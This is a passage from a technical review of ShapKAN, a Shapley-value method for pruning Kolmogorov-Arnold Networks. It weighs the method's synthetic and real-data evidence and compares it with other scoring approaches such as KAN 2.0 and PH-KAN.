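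On the other two functions, both methods kept the same node. Yet for exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²), the published result has x₂² for ShapKAN and x₂ for the default method. Since the pruned networks were the same, this difference must come from the matching step, where x₂² and x₂ both fit the curve on [0, 1] almost perfectly.

This is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because the incorrect formulas differ in kind from the correct ones. But it consists of only two successes, each on one fixed model with a person guiding the matching. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this human involvement made repeated random trials infeasible.

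### Three real datasets

The networks for real data have three or four hidden layers, so coalitions could matter here. Fan and colleagues predicted income from census records, classified handwritten digits, and ran a regression on Airbnb listings. They pruned the networks by varying amounts and repeated each experiment ten times.

ShapKAN consistently beat both the default method and DropKAN, a version of dropout for KANs, which did worst on all three datasets. These results are the paper's best support for ShapKAN as a practical pruning method. They don't show where the improvement comes from, because the paper doesn't compare ShapKAN with the average of each node's curves or with deleting one node at a time.

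An ordinary network of similar size (8,698 parameters against 8,796 for the census data, for example) also performed strongly on every task. Fan and colleagues answer that ShapKAN is competitive and can recover formulas too. Recovering formulas is a real advantage of KANs in general, but Fan and colleagues demonstrated it only on the synthetic functions. The pruning comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary network was pruned by removing individual weights, while ShapKAN removes whole nodes.

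The network in the digit experiment has ten outputs, so the average output in the paper's definition is a list of ten numbers. The paper's formula doesn't determine whether to average them, score each separately or use the output for the correct digit, so anyone reproducing the experiment also has to make that choice.

### Other ways to score a KAN

Fan and colleagues correctly identify a weakness in the default method they compare against, which is that the standard KAN software computes scores from whatever data last passed through the network. Running the network on a new range of inputs therefore changes the scores. One remedy is to run the training data again just before pruning. *PH-KAN* (2026), which uses KANs to model physical systems, does this and still compares the sizes of incoming and outgoing curves, as the original method did. ShapKAN scores also depend on the choice of data,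 so they need the same precaution.

*KAN 2.0* had already replaced the original score in 2024, on the grounds that a large curve is irrelevant if later parts of the network ignore it. The newer score starts at 1 for each output and works backwards. A node with score $A_j$ passes some of it to each node i below, in proportion to the standard deviation $E_{ji}$ of the curve between them:

$$A_i=\sum_j A_j\,\frac{E_{ji}}{N_j}$$

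Here $N_j$ is the standard deviation of node j's total. Adding a constant to a curve changes neither standard deviation, so the score avoids the problem of cancelling constants. For the function (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², in which all four inputs are equally important, it ranked them equally, while the older score wrongly ranked x₃ and x₄ higher.

These scores don't have to add up to 1. For the independent curves x and x² on [−1, 1], they are 0.89 and 0.46, which total 1.35. The default scores in the ShapKAN paper have similar totals on the half-ranges, so they may be scores of this newer kind without rescaling. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) uses a similar score, with the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. Both methods pass credit back layer by layer, so their scores aren't Shapley values of the whole network, and two curves that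 always cancel would both get high scores.

Other researchers score edges. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) removes edges whose average activation is below 0.01, then trains a second network to predict which edges will be removed. If those averages are signed, then for edges that lead to the output they are exactly the ShapKAN scores of the last hidden layer, computed without a cooperative game. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026), a physics paper, scores an edge by how strongly the loss responds to changes in its curve. It averages the absolute size of that response, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives each edge a gate that training can close, so it doesn't need to score a finished network.

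*Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging* (Murthy, 2026) scores the inputs, which are small volumes of a brain scan, and checks the scores by inserting and deleting those volumes. The scores help with interpreting a diagnosis but don't identify which nodes to prune.

In *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025), a study of how materials deform, the network predicted a material's stored energy, but the researchers needed the stress, which depends on the energy's derivatives. Pruning by the original score did harm because it often removed nodes that barely affected the energy but strongly affected its derivatives. For example, the curve 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. ShapKAN would also miss this curve if its value function were the average output, because the curve averages almost zero. A Shapley score could detect it if v were minus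 the error in the predicted stress.
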